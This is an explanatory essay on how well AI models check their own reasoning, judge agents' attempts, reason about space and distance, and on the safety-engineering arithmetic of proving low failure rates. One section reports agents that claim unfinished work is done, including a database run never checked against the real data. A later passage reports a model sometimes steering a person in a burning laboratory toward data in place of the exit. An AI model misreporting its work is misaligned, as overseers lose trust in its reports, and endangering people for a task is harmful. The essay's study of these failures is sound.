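Reasoning models now write "wait" without being told to. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions of several model families for phrases like this and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Most of the checks models make while reasoning change nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning steps of four open models on maths problems. Steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. In the model the paper analyses most closely, 40% to 58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed it. The share of self-comment was highest on the easiest of the four problem sets, so the models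 did not reserve their checks for harder problems.

This doesn't prove that the rechecks were bad. If 90% of the earlier results were right, a perfect checker would also confirm 90% of them. The quality of the checks depends on how many wrong results they confirmed, which can't be worked out from the share of confirmations alone. Long and colleagues do have evidence that many checks were unnecessary. Their program compares each new recheck with a store of earlier ones and cuts it short if similar rechecks rarely found an error. This reduced token use by up to 20% while accuracy stayed about the same.

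Models that check their work while reasoning may also gain little from reviewing it afterward. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models judged their own finished solutions, and they suggest that the models had already caught the errors they could. If so, asking such a model "are you sure?" would add little to the answer's reliability, even if the reply is reassuring.

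### Finding the step that went wrong

A model that knows an answer is wrong still has to find the mistake. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, make this easier by having the model produce its reasoning one numbered step at a time. The procedure then runs in a loop:

1. A checker decides whether the final answer is right. If it is, the loop ends.
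2. The model reads the numbered steps and names the first wrong one.
3. The program deletes that step and everything after it.
4. The model continues from the last remaining step, and the loop starts again.

The tests covered eight open models and used maths, science and common-sense questions. When the reasoning was written in numbered steps, 60% to 80% of the cuts left only sound reasoning, compared with 30% to 45% when it was written as ordinary continuous text. A sound beginning made the next attempt two to four times as likely to succeed. The reference for the first wrong step combined the answers of three larger models, which all agreed only about half the time, so these percentages are more reliable as a comparison than as exact measurements.

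When step 1 used an answer key to check the answers, accuracy rose by 20% to 40%. When the model checked its own answers, most of this gain disappeared. The loop made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

Samanta and colleagues also tried nine checks per answer instead of one, and combined them using different rules. The middle columns of the table give their results, averaged over models, tasks and rounds. The last two columns apply the formula for the value of a check to a model that is right 80% of the time.

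| Rule for passing an answer | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | All answers that pass | Passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check approves | 66.9% | 31.7% | 60% | 89% |
| Most of nine approve | 69.9% | 29.8% | 62% | 90% |
| At least one of nine approves | 94.6% | 65.3% | 89% | 85% |
| All nine approve | 30.9% | 5.4% | 26% | 96% |

Taking the majority of nine checks is barely better than using a single check, which suggests that the nine tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring all nine to approve removes most wrong answers, but it also rejects more than two thirds of the right ones. Under this rule, the hospital's pharmacists would have to handle about three quarters of the doses, and one in 25 of the doses that passed would still be wrong.

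The loop did the most damage when the model rejected an answer but couldn't name a wrong step, or when it ran out of attempts. In those cases, the loop spoiled 51% and 77%, respectively, of the answers that were right at the start. Samanta and colleagues therefore had the program return to the first answer whenever the loop ended in either way. With this safeguard, the loop repaired slightly more answers than it broke, even without an answer key, and did better than two older self-correction methods on seven of the eight models.

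### Training a model to check

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become good checkers as they become good solvers. The study trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on maths. One version received a reward for solving problems. The other received a reward only for correctly judging its own solutions, using an equal mix of right and wrong ones. Both versions then judged solutions written by another model. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

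| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to check answers made all three models better at checking. Chen and colleagues conclude that training to solve problems brings no similar improvement. This is clear for the two smaller models, but in the largest, training to solve helped almost as much as training to check. Three small models aren't enough to tell whether the difference between the two kinds of training disappears as models get larger.

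The models trained only to check answers also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check averaged 38.4% on six maths tests, compared with 38.9% for the version trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Poor self-checking is therefore at least partly a result of what developers have chosen to reward. But to reward accurate checking, developers need problems with known answers, which are plentiful in maths but not in the care of individual patients.

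### A different model as judge

If a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it checks its own answers, a different model might check them better. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checks by another model in the same family, and most from checks by a model from a different family.

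Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that a judge accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled its own, even when those models came from a different family. For checking the dosing model, a judge that tends to write different solutions may therefore be a better choice than the judge with the highest score.

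The gains from checking also depended on the task. They were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles with many conditions, and school and competition maths. They were smaller for multiplying tables of numbers, where checking takes as much work as solving, and for questions about science, society and everyday facts, where the judge needs the same knowledge as the solver. A prescription involves both kinds of task. A judge could probably catch a slip in 12 × 10, but it would have to know the correct dose per kilogram to catch a wrong one.

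More recently, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to pick the best of an agent's several attempts at the same task. An ordinary judge gives each attempt a whole-number score, which produces many ties. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the attempt gets 4.4. They also repeat the scoring several times and use separate criteria, such as whether the output matches the request and whether the logs contain errors.

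On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of single attempts. When Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts, the success rate rose to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among attempts by three different models. The three models averaged 76.1% by themselves, and the best of them scored 76.8%. Gemini's choices raised the success rate to 78.2%, while a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%.

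The judge also helped on MedAgentBench, the closest of these tests to the hospital's problem, in which agents look up patients' details and guidelines in a simulated records system. When the judge chose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.3%, so more than a quarter of the tasks still failed.

These are improvements over the self-critique of 2023, on agents' work as well as puzzles. But the judge captured only about 40% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. Its task was also easier than a safety check, because it only had to pick the best of five attempts, not establish that the best one was good enough. On about 8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, all five were wrong. As Kwok and colleagues point out, repeating the evaluation averages out random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place.

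### Agents that report unfinished work as done

An agent has to decide for itself when a task is complete. If the dosing agent ends with "Prescription drafted, interactions checked", that statement is another self-check, which the model generated from its record of the run. A false report of completion is therefore a form of false acceptance, and it can do more harm than a visible failure because it doesn't prompt anyone to step in.

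Kwok and colleagues describe two runs that show how hard such a failure can be to see. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results, and in both runs it produced a faster query. In the successful run, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two sets of results. In the other, it created a new database and never compared the queries on the real one, so it had no good evidence that they were equivalent.

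The judge detected the difference but treated it as minor. In 100 evaluations with scores from 1 to 5, it gave the two runs the same score 88 times and preferred the right one 12 times. With averaged probabilities on a 20-point scale, there were no ties, and the judge preferred the right run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. This is an improvement for choosing between two attempts, but ties could be more useful for a safety check, because the hospital could take them as a sign that the judge couldn't separate the two runs and that a person should look.

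Judge scores are also of limited use for monitoring a run in progress. Kwok and colleagues suggest using the judge's score as a measure of progress. They measured how steadily it rose from step to step, on a scale where 1 means it never fell. Successful runs averaged 0.85 and failed runs 0.77. A steadily rising score is therefore poor evidence that the agent is making progress, although failed runs may still have lower scores overall.

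An agent's success rate doesn't measure how often it falsely reports success. GPT-5.5 failed on about 17% of its single attempts at Terminal-Bench, but a failed attempt isn't always a false report, because some agents report that they failed and others run out of time. To measure false reports, testers have to record both what the agent claimed and whether its result passed an independent test. Suppose the dosing agent completes 900 of 1,000 prescriptions correctly and reports them all as done, but also reports half of its 100 failures as done. A doctor then receives 950 reports of completion, of which 50, or one in 19, are false.

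A stated confidence would be more informative than "done" if it varied with the agent's actual chances of being right. An agent that always claimed 90% confidence and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor couldn't use the figure to decide which prescriptions to check.

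## Reasoning about space and measurement

Suppose the hospital gives its agent a camera. A nurse draws up the antibiotic, holds the syringe in front of the camera and asks whether it contains 2.4 millilitres. The hospital is also thinking of buying a robot to fetch medicines from the storeroom. Both jobs need spatial reasoning, a term that covers several abilities:

- Relations: where things are relative to each other, such as left of, behind or inside.
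- Changes of viewpoint: how the same scene looks from somewhere else. A cabinet on the robot's left may be on the right of a nurse who is facing the robot.
- Route planning: finding a series of moves that reaches a goal without hitting anything.
- Measurement: distances, sizes and angles in units, such as 40 centimetres or 15 degrees.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might correctly locate the cabinet's handle to the right of the label but still move the robot's hand 10 centimetres too far.

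### How a model turns a picture into tokens

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It first has to convert each picture into tokens. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. The program resizes the picture to dimensions the model accepts, say 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.
2. It cuts the picture into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 64 rows of 64, or 4,096 patches.
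3. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, so 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a new list of numbers that represents the patch.
4. The model adds information about the patch's row and column, because attention by itself ignores order. Several layers of attention then combine each patch with the others.
5. To save computation, many models merge neighbouring patches, for example four into one. This leaves 1,024 visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the text.

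Fine detail can disappear when the program shrinks the picture or the model merges patches. If the syringe is 100 pixels long in the resized picture and its scale has 50 marks, the marks are two pixels apart. A single visual token then covers 16 marks and may not preserve which one the plunger has reached.

The row and column tell the model where a patch lies in the picture, but not how far away the object in it was. The camera has already discarded that information. In a simple camera, an object's height in the picture is

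h = f × H / Z,

where H is its real height, Z is its distance from the camera, and f is the focal length. A 10-centimetre bottle half a metre away and a 20-centimetre bottle one metre away have the same height in the picture. The model can estimate the scale from familiar objects, since most doors are about two metres high, but this fails if the object has an unusual size. Zooming or cropping also changes how large things look, and the model often receives no information about the lens.

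Two pictures taken from different positions contain more information about depth than one, but the model has to work out how the camera moved between them. Even then, the overall scale is unknown unless the model has at least one real distance.

Programs built specifically to reconstruct depth have the same difficulty with scale. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), which describes a collection of three-dimensional scans of real places, tested several of them on 20 scenes. It rescaled each program's output before scoring, so a wrong overall scale did not affect the score. With five pictures per scene, the most accurate program's depths were still off by 6% on average, or 6 centimetres at a distance of one metre.

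### Where the early figures come from

Cummings bases her argument that generative AI cannot reason about space on figures from two papers about models that are now several generations old.

*Mind's Eye of LLMs* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's route planning on 496 maps drawn in text symbols, none larger than 7 by 9 squares. GPT-4 had to give the moves that lead from a house to an office. It reached the office on 10.3% of the maps (51) when the prompt told it not to draw its progress, and on 14.7% (73) when the prompt told it to redraw the map after each step. A version of GPT-4 that received the maps as pictures reached the office on only 5.7%.

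Cummings attributes the improvement to visualising "grid tiling", but tiling was a separate task in which GPT-4 had to choose the right orientation of a shape to fill a gap in a rectangle. Drawing raised its tiling score from 47% to 64%. Better drawings might have helped more. Only 26% of GPT-4's final maps in the navigation tasks were accurate, and even with an accurate map it answered correctly just 65% of the time.

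The success rate is also a strict measure, because one wrong move near the end makes the whole route a failure. On average, GPT-4 completed 37% of the route without drawing and 41% with it.

The figures for image generators, 7.9% to 53.3%, come from *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022). *DALL-Eval* tested whether each model could draw two objects in one of four relations, such as a car to the right of a dog. An object-detection program then checked whether both objects were present and in the right places. Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 7.9%. minDALL-E, a public imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E, scored 53.3% after extra training on half of the available examples and 50.7% after extra training on all of them.

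The full range was wider, because a third model, DALL-E Small, scored 2.4%. Cummings names DALL-E as an example, but Cho and colleagues couldn't test the original because OpenAI had not released it. The detection program probably scored Stable Diffusion too low. On a sample of 50 pictures, it accepted 4%, while a human judge accepted 16%. The test measures whether a model can draw a relation, not whether it can recognise one in a photograph or plan a route.

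### Relations and viewpoints in 2026

*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) provides a more recent comparison of models with people on a range of spatial tasks, which models answer either in text or by producing a picture. People scored 87.8%, compared with 61.0% for GPT-5.4, the best model that answered in text, and 54.5% for GPT Image 2, the best that answered in pictures. The gap was widest on the tasks labelled "understanding", where people scored 85.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 44.3%. The paper attributes the difficulty mostly to keeping track of spatial relations and changing viewpoint, and less to long reasoning in general.

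*Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on four sets of questions about pictures. (This is a different team from the one that measured rounding errors.) MindCube-Tiny requires a model to combine several views of a scene. The SPAR-Bench questions concern relations between objects, those from BLINK concern spatial perception, and those from ViewSpatial concern where things are from the viewpoint of the camera or of a person in the scene. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

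| Model | MindCube-Tiny | SPAR-Bench | BLINK | ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.2 | 70.2 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.9 | 72.0 | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 90.6 | 71.9 | 91.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.2 | 69.8 | 90.0 | 57.9 |
| S-Mind, 9 billion parameters | 88.7 | 71.6 | 77.8 | 58.1 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at low effort and might do better with more reasoning, but all five models did worst on ViewSpatial, where they scored within about two points of each other. GPT-6 Astra scored 61% on questions from a person's viewpoint and 53% on those from the camera's own, so imagining another viewpoint can't be the only difficulty.

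Fu and colleagues also examined the internals of small open models. They trained a probe, a small program that estimates the three-dimensional position of each part of a picture from the model's internal numbers. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe recovered 61% of the positions in the first picture of a scene but only 11% in the other pictures, where it had to place everything relative to the first. The model represented each picture fairly well but hardly combined them into one scene.

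A second probe, which tested changes of viewpoint, showed that the models perceived the scene correctly but did not rotate it. When a separate program rotated the scene for the model, the relation between two objects was correct 95% of the time. When the probe tested for the relation as seen from the new viewpoint, it was correct only 33% of the time where the model's reasoning first mentioned the objects, and 47% at the last mention.

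Training can fix much of this. S-Mind, the last model in the table, learned to store a scene in special tokens and regenerate them at each change of viewpoint. In the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version, the probes' success rose to 65% for joining pictures and 82% for changing viewpoint. On 274 questions about how the camera had moved between two pictures, this version answered 96% correctly, compared with 53% to 57% for the same model after ordinary training.

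These weaknesses are therefore not permanent features of generative models. But the 274 questions come from MindCube, which also supplied part of S-Mind's training data, and on ViewSpatial even the larger version reached only 58%. The hospital's storeroom will also differ somewhat from the pictures in both benchmarks.

### Measuring distance

Models are much better at comparing distances than at measuring them. *Ropedia Xperience 2* tested models on 500 questions about the 20 scanned scenes. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-6 Astra, set to high effort, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had the best overall score.

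| Type of question | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| Relative position | 92.8 | 91.6 |
| Depth | 91.6 | 97.6 |
| Rotation | 72.3 | 69.9 |
| Translation (movement from one place to another) | 50.0 | 54.8 |
| Distance | 27.4 | 33.3 |
| All questions | 71.8 | 74.2 |

Only the distance questions required a number, and the scoring was lenient. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 centimetres or 10% of the true distance, whichever was larger. GPT-6 Astra still got 61 of the 84 questions wrong. A robot reaching for a shelf two metres away would need a much smaller error than the 20 centimetres this rule allows.

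The two models' scores on distance differ by five answers, which may be chance with so few questions. GPT-5, also from 2025, got 15 of the 84 right and GPT-6 Astra got 23, which is some progress, but much less than on many other tests.

Other benchmarks can make measurement look better than this. *SpatialMind* (2026) reports that a specialised 10-billion-parameter model scored 72.3 on VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Each numerical answer is checked against ten error limits, from 50% down to 5%, and earns a tenth of the credit for each limit it meets. An estimate that is 28% too long meets five of them and gets half credit. A score of 72 on such questions therefore doesn't mean 72% of the measurements were accurate enough to use.

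The same weakness appears when a model builds a scene instead of answering questions about one. GPT-6 Astra built a simulated room from photographs, without measured geometry, and objects in it differed in size and position from those in the scan.

### What grid puzzles show

Progress on grid puzzles has been very fast. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its model scored 95.0%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small grid games whose rules the player has to discover by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both tests, released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses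 to compare models, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Route planning on text maps has improved too. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Not Found (404)*, ran five models 30 times on each of three maps. GPT-5 found a valid route in all 90 runs. On two other maps with unknown squares, it succeeded in 58 of 60. The older GPT-4o found a route in 80% of its runs on the easiest map and in none on the other four. A run also counted as a failure if the model altered the map's layout while copying it, so not every failure was a planning error, and five maps are a small sample. Even so, some language models can now plan a route on a small grid.

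To solve these puzzles, a model has to recognise shapes, rotate or reflect them, keep track of what has moved, and work out unfamiliar rules. Most of these abilities would help a robot in a storeroom where somebody has rearranged the shelves.

But the grid gives the model everything that a camera makes uncertain. Each object occupies a known square, without shadows or reflections, and every distance is a whole number of squares, so the model doesn't have to measure anything. A wrong move in a game loses some points or forces a restart, whereas a robot that knocks over a bottle can't take the move back. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 27.4% on distances in real rooms are compatible because the tests measure different abilities.

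### Robots and navigation

Han and colleagues also gave models the same kind of problem in words and in pictures. In the text version, a character starts facing north and makes a series of turns, and the model must say which way the character ends up facing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 98% and 100% at all three levels of difficulty. GPT-5 scored 98%, 82% and 100%, doing worst at the middle level.

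In the picture version, the models looked at five frames from each of 100 short walks and decided whether the camera had turned left or right. GPT-5 got 64% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the models tended to answer "right" whichever way the camera had turned.

GPT-5 scored much higher, at 92%, when it had to choose which of two frames was missing from a walk. However, the correct frame was always option (b), so a model that tended to pick (b) for any reason would also have scored well.

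In the study's best-known test, a graduate student is trapped in a burning laboratory the day before a thesis deadline, and all the important data are in the professor's office. The model must choose which of four places to lead the student to. In 100 runs with the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit 67 times, the professor's office 32 times, and a server room mentioned only in the list of options once. GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time.

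This test is entirely in text and is more about priorities than space. Here too, a single test run could easily have missed the danger.

A robot can also use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The best models are now good at short, familiar tasks. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 simulated attempts, or about one failure in 42, on LIBERO, a set of tasks such as moving household objects. On the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, the model succeeded 88% of the time overall, but only 72% of the time at placing a can in a basket under normal conditions.

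*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a model called VLAct on real robots. The model succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at short tasks of a kind it had seen in training, such as stacking cubes or pressing a button. On longer tasks with unfamiliar conditions, it scored 82.5%, compared with 47.5% for a similar model without the same preparation. With only ten attempts per task, a single failure changes a task's result by ten percentage points.

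The longer tasks were also scored by step, so a robot that finished two of the three steps in clearing a table would score about 67% without clearing it. If all the long tasks had three steps, a score of 82.5% could mean that the robot completed the whole task in anywhere from 48% to 82% of its attempts. In the hospital, a robot that takes the right bottle from the shelf but delivers it to the wrong bed has failed, yet this kind of scoring would give it partial credit.

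Better geometry can make a large difference. In *Ropedia Xperience 2*, a simulated robot succeeded in all 30 test runs of an eight-part task that included heating a mug in a microwave and carrying it to a bedside table. The simulation came from a scan with real measurements, and a separate program controlled each part of the task. The result doesn't show that a general model could have planned the task from pictures, because the test covered only one task in one simulated home and the designers had divided the task into parts beforehand.

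### One degree at the tip of a tool

A robot has to turn its judgement of a scene into angles, and small errors in angle grow with distance. If an arm of length L points in a direction that is wrong by an angle θ, its tip misses by about

d = L × tan(θ).

The tangent of 1 degree is about 0.0175, so a 1-degree error in angle makes a needle miss by about 1.7 millimetres if its tip is 10 centimetres from the pivot, and makes a one-metre arm miss by about 17 millimetres. An error of 17 millimetres hardly matters when a robot is picking up a box of gloves, but even 1.7 millimetres could be too much when a needle is aimed at a vein a few millimetres wide.

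To keep the tip of the longer arm within one millimetre of its target, the angle must be accurate to within 0.06 degrees. A model that gives angles in whole degrees can't achieve this even if it perceives the scene perfectly, because rounding alone can put the angle off by up to half a degree, or about 9 millimetres at one metre.

Robots can reduce such errors by tracking the tool's tip as it moves and correcting its course, but the correction can only be as accurate as the measurement of the remaining gap. If the model estimates that gap from the same kind of picture, and is often wrong by more than 10 centimetres, it may stop short or keep pushing after the tool has reached its target.

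### Why a model tends to approve its own mistaken action

As noted earlier, self-checking catches slips better than false beliefs, and this is especially true when the model works from pictures. Suppose the robot's model mistakes a large bottle at the back of the shelf for a small one at the front, and plans to reach 40 centimetres when the bottle is 60 centimetres away. Before the arm moves, the program prompts the model to check whether the plan is safe. The model uses the same visual tokens, in which the bottle still appears to be at the front, so a 40-centimetre reach appears correct.

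If the model has already written "the bottle is 40 centimetres away", the check may confirm only that the plan matches that sentence. In the syringe example, asking the model to look again doesn't restore the marks lost when the program shrank the picture.

A checker can therefore seem reliable on text but perform badly on camera images. For example, a model might plan 150 wrong movements, 50 because it planned badly from a correct reading of the scene and 100 because it planned well from a misreading. If its check catches 90% of the planning errors but only 5% of the misreadings, it stops 45 of the first group and five of the second, and the other 100 wrong movements go ahead. The false acceptance rate is 67%, whereas a test containing only planning errors would have put it at 10%.

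Repeating the check won't remove a consistent bias, such as the lean towards "right" in the turning test. Moving the camera can help if the model can combine the two views, which small open models did poorly without special training. A distance sensor would help more, because it measures the 60 centimetres directly and the program can compare the measurement with the planned reach without using the model.

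## What safety engineering demands, and why testing alone cannot supply it

Before the hospital lets the dosing agent or the storeroom robot act without a person checking each step, it needs good reason to believe that serious failures will be rare. Engineers have for decades had to provide such reasons for aircraft, reactors and medical equipment. They inspect the software's design as well as testing it, because nobody could run enough tests to show that failures are rare enough for the most demanding uses.

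### How conventional software earns trust

The hospital already relies on safety-critical software in its infusion pumps, which deliver a drug into a vein at a set rate. In simplified form, the engineers who develop a pump's software do the following:

1. Hazard analysis: they list the ways the pump could hurt a patient, such as delivering too much of the drug, and work out what could cause each one.
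2. Requirements: they turn each cause into a rule they can test. For example, the pump must stop its motor within 0.2 seconds if the pressure in the tube exceeds a limit.
3. Tracing: they record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. Code that matches no requirement needs an explanation.
4. Structural coverage: they measure how much of the code the tests have exercised.
5. Timing: they calculate the longest time the code can take, since a command to stop is useless if it arrives late.
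6. Repeatable tests: they run the same tests after every change. If a test used to pass and now fails, the change is probably to blame.
7. Safety case: they write an argument, backed by all this evidence, that the pump is safe enough for its stated use.

Test coverage criteria vary in strictness. Suppose the code stops the motor if the motor is running and either the pressure is high or the door is open.

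| Test | Pressure high | Door open | Motor running | Stop command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

Test 1 is enough for statement coverage because it executes the stop command. Decision coverage requires both outcomes, so it needs tests 1 and 2. The strictest criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pressure, tests 2 and 3 only in the door, and tests 1 and 4 only in the motor, so these four tests satisfy MC/DC without the other four combinations.

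### Integrity levels and target failure rates

Safety standards require more of this work when a failure would do more harm. DO-178C, the main standard for civil aircraft software, has five levels. The last column of the table comes from separate guidance on aircraft systems.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required | Limit for the aircraft system, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
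| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC | 1 in 1 billion |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision | 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | Statement | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

DO-178C doesn't give a failure rate for software at any level. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the usual statement of the billion-hour requirement excludes software faults.

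IEC 61508 covers programmable safety equipment in industry. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes the standard's scope as generally everything except avionics and medical equipment. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate limits for functions that act continuously and those that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown.

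| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Probability of failing on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

ISO 26262, the standard for cars, grades each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. It then assigns the hazard a level from A to D, or no level if ordinary quality management is enough. Level D applies to hazards that could kill, arise in common situations, and leave most drivers little chance of preventing the harm. The target at that level is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but it covers only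 random hardware failures. For software, ISO 26262 prescribes development and testing methods.

IEC 61508 comes closest to requiring a measured software failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but acknowledges elsewhere that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

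### How many tests a failure rate takes

Deterministic software can have a failure rate because its inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world. In 1993, Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program doesn't wear out and handles each input either correctly or incorrectly. But if it always fails on one input in a million, its failures look random to the people who use it.

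Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet, and testers draw n inputs at random from the same mix. The probability that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, a failure rate of 1% is therefore still plausible. To show at this level of confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need to run it for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running side by side would take 342 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours in total.

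Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time t is

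t₀ / (t₀ + t),

so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer would have to watch a billion hours first. An observer can reach that level of confidence sooner only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and that belief needs its own justification.

The target of one critical failure per billion hours isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many systems that could cause a disaster.

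### Where testing is enough

For a safety function that acts only on demand, 30 tests without a failure are enough to support the upper limit of SIL 1, and 30,000 are enough for SIL 4. A shutdown system that rarely has to act is therefore much easier to test than a flight control system that acts many times a second.

Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives ten inputs a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, their target requires 1.14 million years of testing. If the system receives one input a day, the same target requires 1.3 years, because testers can feed it inputs much faster than it would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli caution that these figures are optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

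The dosing model is also a slow system in this sense. Suppose the hospital wants no more than one wrong dose in a million. To show this, it needs 3 million correct answers in a row. If each takes ten seconds and 100 can run at once, the computing takes less than four days. Checking the answers would take much longer, since a pharmacist who spent one minute on each would need about 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 working years. A program that could work out the right dose for every case would check them faster, but the hospital could then use it to set the doses instead of the model.

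Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, so doubt has shifted to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each answer is right. For an open-ended answer in ordinary language, the oracle might be another language model, which can accept wrong answers.

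Current models still fail far too often for the 3/n rule to be the main obstacle. The best result reported earlier on MedAgentBench, the simulated records system, was 73.3%, and detecting a failure rate of 27% takes far fewer than 3 million runs. The rule begins to matter once failures are so rare that a test of reasonable length finds none.

The tests also have to represent actual use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can differ greatly between sites and that nobody knows how to predict reliability at one site from reliability at another. The hospital would learn little about the program's reliability for children from three million tests on adult patients.

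Not every application needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons are known to be quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Similarly, if a hospital's present procedure gave a wrong dose once in 1,000 prescriptions, about 3,000 error-free prescriptions would be reasonable evidence that a replacement was no worse, provided its errors were no more dangerous.

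### Attempts to get around the limit

Engineers have tried to justify confidence in very low failure rates without such long tests, for example by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten tests a second.

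Testing improves reliability more slowly as it goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, testing for 12 times as long made the average time between failures less than four times longer. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

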